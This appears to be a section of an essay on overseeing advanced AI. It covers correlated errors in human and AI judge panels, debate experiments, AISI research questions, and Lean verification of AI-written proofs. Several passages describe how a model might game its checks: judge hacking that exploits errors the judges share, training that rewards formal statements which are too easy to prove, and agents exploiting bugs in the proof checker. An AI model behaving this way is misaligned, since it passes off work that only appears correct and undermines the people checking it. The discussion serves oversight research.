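Real judges are seldom independent, because they have read the same newspapers and tend to find the same things persuasive. Suppose each judge gives an answer a score, the error in one judge's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The error in the average score of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

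Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the variance falls from 1 with one judge to 0.4 with seven, but no number of judges can bring it below 0.3. The remaining variance comes from errors that all the judges share, such as a tendency to overrate long answers. Judge hacking would concentrate on these shared errors, because a trick that fools only one member of a panel seldom changes the result.

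One can also express the problem as the number of independent judges who would be as informative as the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. Kohli had nine AI models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

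The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

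Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be cases where the models were right and the majority was wrong. The annotators' errors were less correlated than the models'. By the same measure, the annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, which is more than any number of these AI models could provide. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, may not work for supervising AI systems that do safety research, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

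### Voting, weighting and discussion in practice

Carro and colleagues tested panels by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members never met, and the researchers counted their verdicts. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it.

About half of the difference between this gain and the 10-point gain for individuals comes from the panels' lower starting point. Individuals began at 48%, and a majority vote moves accuracy further from 50% in either direction, so the panels began lower still. Voting raised final accuracy about four points above the individuals' 59%, roughly what the formula predicts for three independent judges.

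A panel can also give more weight to confident members. If judges are independent and know their own chances of being right, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A judge who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and outvotes two judges who are right 60% of the time, who get 0.41 each. Weighting by confidence goes wrong when a mistake is common and confidently held, as with the bat and the ball. A simpler weighting by stated confidence brought Carro and colleagues' groups to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people. The improvement over plain voting was two groups out of 72, so it is weak evidence for weighting.

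The makeup of the three-person panels mattered much more than how their votes were counted. When most members started with the correct general belief, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate. When most started with the false one, the majority was right 42% of the time, or 44% when votes were weighted.

Discussion did not help either. Some people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everybody to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Others talked with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, again a change small enough to be due to chance.

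Groups that discuss the Wason selection task do far better than this, because a member who has solved the puzzle can show the others why the answer is right. On a factual question, such as whether Concorde carried passengers, a member who knows the answer can only state it, because the group lacks, in Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the information it needs to recognise the correct answer.

Discussion between AI judges sometimes made them less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. When the three had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels that mixed models and personas, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Going from three judges to seven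 did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any kind of panel. These results suggest that variety matters more than size, although the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from mixing models or mixing personas.

### A research programme on human error

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wants researchers to find out which of these methods work. It is inviting proposals through The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million. AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes the task as designing training so that a model produces good outputs even though its raters know less than it does and make systematic errors.

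AISI asks whether training improves when developers give less weight to unsure or badly calibrated raters, pool many ratings, or have raters discuss their views first. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that pooling helps a little and discussion doesn't, but the researchers measured only the accuracy of verdicts and didn't train a model on them. A small gain in accuracy could matter more in training if it removes an error that the model would otherwise exploit, or not matter at all if the errors that raters share remain.

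AISI also asks how raters should spend their time. More thought per rating means fewer ratings, and in theory people should decide quickly when a question is very easy or so hard that further thought won't help. It is unknown whether people do this when they judge AI. Another question is whether raters with AI assistants rely on them too little or too much, given how accurate the assistants are.

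A second part of the programme is to test oversight methods with people, who can also play the debaters if AI systems are not yet good enough. Later experiments with human debaters have not used the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano proposed, which is hard to reproduce with people. AISI would like people to try prover-estimator debate, which so far has only theoretical support. It also asks whether small changes to a debate produce large changes in the verdict, which it believes nobody has studied with human participants.

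Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, place this work in a wider argument. They point out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from selecting training data to auditing finished systems, yet know little about how good that judgement is. They name five bottlenecks:

- biased judgement that changes with the context
- values that differ between people and are open to dispute
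- limited attention, and a limit on how much people can review
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to verify the answer

Panels ease some of these problems more than others. Several people can review more than one person can, but a panel keeps the biases that most people share. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention people's tendencies to change their preference when an irrelevant alternative appears and to stop searching once an answer seems good enough. They note that researchers have rarely applied what psychologists know about such effects to people's ratings of AI-written text.

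When panel members disagree because their values differ, the disagreement is not an error, and averaging their judgments hides the minority's view. If only a few members have the expertise to verify an answer, a majority vote may overrule them, so it would be better to identify them and rely on their verdict. If no member can verify it, the developer needs other judges or a different kind of evidence.

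## Mathematicians checking proofs written by AI

Mathematics can sometimes provide a different kind of evidence, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check which. AI systems now prove theorems that most mathematicians could not prove themselves, so nearly everyone who reads the proofs knows less than the system that wrote them.

### How mathematicians judge one another's proofs

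A written proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, so the author's name should not matter. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos tested this in three experiments with undergraduates and research mathematicians, reported in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009). One argument, by the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, gave informal reasons to think that the decimals of pi contain a million sevens in a row. In some situations, both students and researchers found an argument more persuasive when they knew that an expert had written it. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that the name has an effect only when readers are already unsure about the argument. Someone reading a proof beyond their ability is unsure from the start.

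Experts can also disagree about a proof that all of them can follow. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They were divided, with many on each side. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Those who accepted it usually stood by their verdict after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians. In the experiments on logic puzzles, by contrast, one person with the right answer could usually convince a group. The mathematicians seem to have disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, which a good argument for either verdict would not resolve.

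Reputation also affects which proofs get a careful reading, because nobody has time to check every claim to have solved a famous problem. In November 2026 Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced on a blog that a mathematician had proved a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026), a mathematician who blogs under that name, thought the announcement was a bad idea because it implied an endorsement. Persiflage admitted never having met the proof's author, but had heard of the author's earlier claims to have solved several other great problems and doubted them. It is reasonable to use an endorsement or a record of big claims to decide what to read first, but neither shows whether a particular proof is right.

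### The manuscripts of October 2026

These cues are little help when one author produces hundreds of proofs at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so for most results readers had little besides the finished text.

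Readers who judged the manuscripts by what experts thought possible would also have doubted a correct result. It concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the important zeros on a single line, but before October nobody had excluded them from even a narrow strip of fixed width beside it. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which rules out a quarter of the region where they might have been. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens called this a result "that I thought was complete science fiction".

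The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues add that 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

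Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%. This counts only mistakes that somebody found within a day, in papers that can run to 200 pages, so it doesn't measure the overall error rate.

The withdrawals also show how far one error can spread when an author builds on its own unchecked work. The model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three are right would be about 86%. Most of the risk would lie in the two earlier papers, which a reader who checked only the 62 pages of the last one would not have examined.

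About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. This is weak evidence for Lean, because there was only one original error, and it would have had a 55% chance of falling in a paper without Lean code even if the code made no difference. The way Lean checks proofs is a better reason to trust the ones it has checked.

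### What a proof checker does

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. To check a theorem, a user writes its statement in Lean, then a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails, regardless of who wrote it or how fluently.

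With Lean, readers therefore no longer need to assess a proof's author or check its steps themselves. The proof's length also matters much less, because Lean's kernel checks every step. In a debate, by contrast, a liar can hide one false claim among a thousand because the judge has time to check only a few.

Until recently, few mathematicians used Lean for their own research because translating a paper into it took so much work. AI can now do much of the translation, and Taylor has written instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. An author who verifies a paper this way has an advantage over an outside reader because the author knows which theorem the code is supposed to prove.

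Somebody still has to run the checker, which can be hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a blog about Lean, describes what happened when Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. The blogger ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete files, and the computer soon ran out of memory. The check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people have to take somebody's word that such a check succeeded. But whether it succeeded is a much simpler question than whether 13 million lines of mathematics are correct, and several people can answer it independently.

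### Proved statements that mean something else

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the author meant. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so subtraction between them stops at zero, and $3-5=0$.

Suppose that an AI system offers a formula $f(n)$ for estimating $\pi(n)$, the number of primes up to $n$, and a Lean proof that for every $n$

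$$(f(n)-\pi(n))^2\le 9$$

A mathematician would take this to mean that the estimate is never off by more than 3. Suppose the formula is $f(n)=0$, which estimates zero primes for every $n$. There are 25 primes up to 100, so in ordinary arithmetic the left side is $(-25)^2=625$ and the statement is false. But with Lean's natural numbers, $0-25$ is 0, and its square is no more than 9. The same happens for every $n$, so Lean accepts the proof.

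The proof correctly shows that the estimate is never more than 3 too high, which is true of a formula that always gives 0. If the author had used integers, which include negative numbers, the same line would have had its intended meaning and Lean would have rejected the proof.

Changing a definition can change a theorem's meaning without changing the theorem's wording. Lean's home page defines a prime as a number $n$ greater than 1 that no number strictly between 1 and $n$ divides. It then gives a proof that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. If the definition left out "greater than 1", 1 would count as a prime, because there are no numbers between 1 and 1. The theorem would be trivial, since 1 divides every number, but it would still appear to be about prime factors.

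Readers can't rely on the English text beside the code. A comment on the same page describes a prime as having "no trivial divisors" instead of "no nontrivial divisors". Every number has trivial divisors, which are 1 and the number itself. Lean ignores comments, so the mistake doesn't affect the proof, but it would mislead anyone who read only the comment.

People can discover some misstatements of a theorem by trying to prove or disprove them. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena shows a Lean version that looks right but allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be 0. This version can be disproved immediately, since $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and might discover why.

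People tend to notice a mistake that makes a formal statement harder to prove, but they can miss one that makes it easier. If a developer rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its work, and the model writes its own statements, training will favour statements that are too easy, much as training on human approval favours answers that fool the raters. Having people write the statements beforehand prevents this, provided they write them correctly.

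The Chinese journalist 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, describes an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, all in material that had passed the machine check. These included false statements and vacuous theorems, which are true only because nothing can satisfy their conditions.

### How much there is left to read

Checking a statement sometimes takes very little work. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement of the model's theorem about the zeta function is nine lines long, while the paper has 199 pages. The statement uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that human experts have checked. A specialist could read those nine lines in minutes and rely on Lean to check the proof.

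Other statements rest on definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Xena's example is the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, whose formal statement needs more than 10,000 extra lines of code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The proof's definitions take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote. Some of them describe the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families on the list. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully.

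According to Xena, the strongest evidence by far that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system managed to prove it. If the definition of one group had been wrong, the whole list would probably have been wrong and the theorem unprovable, just as Fermat's Last Theorem is false if all three numbers can be zero. This argument works well for random slips, but less well for an error that happens to make the theorem easier to prove.

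Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Xena reported in November that many of the papers still had not been through all the necessary tests, though it saw no reason to expect failures. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One of these manuscripts contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

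A reader who took the presence of Lean code as confirmation of the main result would therefore have been wrong in about 13% of cases. In those cases the code was misleading even though the checker worked correctly. The main results may still be true, but readers have to judge their proofs as they would any other unchecked proof.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among the leading experts on Lean, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think that doing it poorly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Mathlib's definitions are trustworthy because people check them, and people check far more slowly than AI writes.

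### Errors in the checker itself

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. For years people found very few that could make it accept a false theorem, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such discoveries. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug rather than prove it, which would be judge hacking with a program as the judge. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

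Lean's users run several separately written checkers on the same proof, in the hope that no two share a bug. They have also begun to prove that a checker is sound. With heavy supervision from Breitner, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

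The proof covers con-leche's own code but not the compiler that turns it into a working program. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug could let a wrong proof pass both versions only if two unrelated compilers had the same bug, which de Moura considers very unlikely. A panel of human judges can seldom be sure that its members are as independent of each other as the two compilers are.

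Mathematicians used the new checker, con-leche, almost at once. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI had written in Lean, and people rushed to check it with con-leche. Persiflage was delighted by the result and looked forward to learning about the proof as mathematicians came to understand it. Mathematicians can be sure that a formally proved theorem is true long before anyone can explain why.

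### Subjects without a proof checker

Lean can settle a question only if people can state it exactly and agree on what to assume. Each step of the argument must also follow with certainty from earlier ones. Programs sometimes meet these conditions, as con-leche does, but people can still misstate what they want proved. If a developer asks for a proof that a program sorts lists but specifies only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

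Policy advice seldom meets any of the conditions. For example, to prove that a rent freeze would make housing more affordable, someone would first have to decide whose housing and which years to consider, and how to count people who can't find a flat. They would also need premises about how landlords and builders respond. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from those premises, but economists mainly disagree about whether the premises are true, which they have to settle with data from actual cities.

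Judgements about research are even harder to check. An AI system may recommend one experiment over another because it seems more likely to produce useful results. This forecast rests on many weak reasons that no fixed rule can combine. If the researchers follow the advice, they will learn how the chosen experiment turned out, but usually not what the other would have shown.
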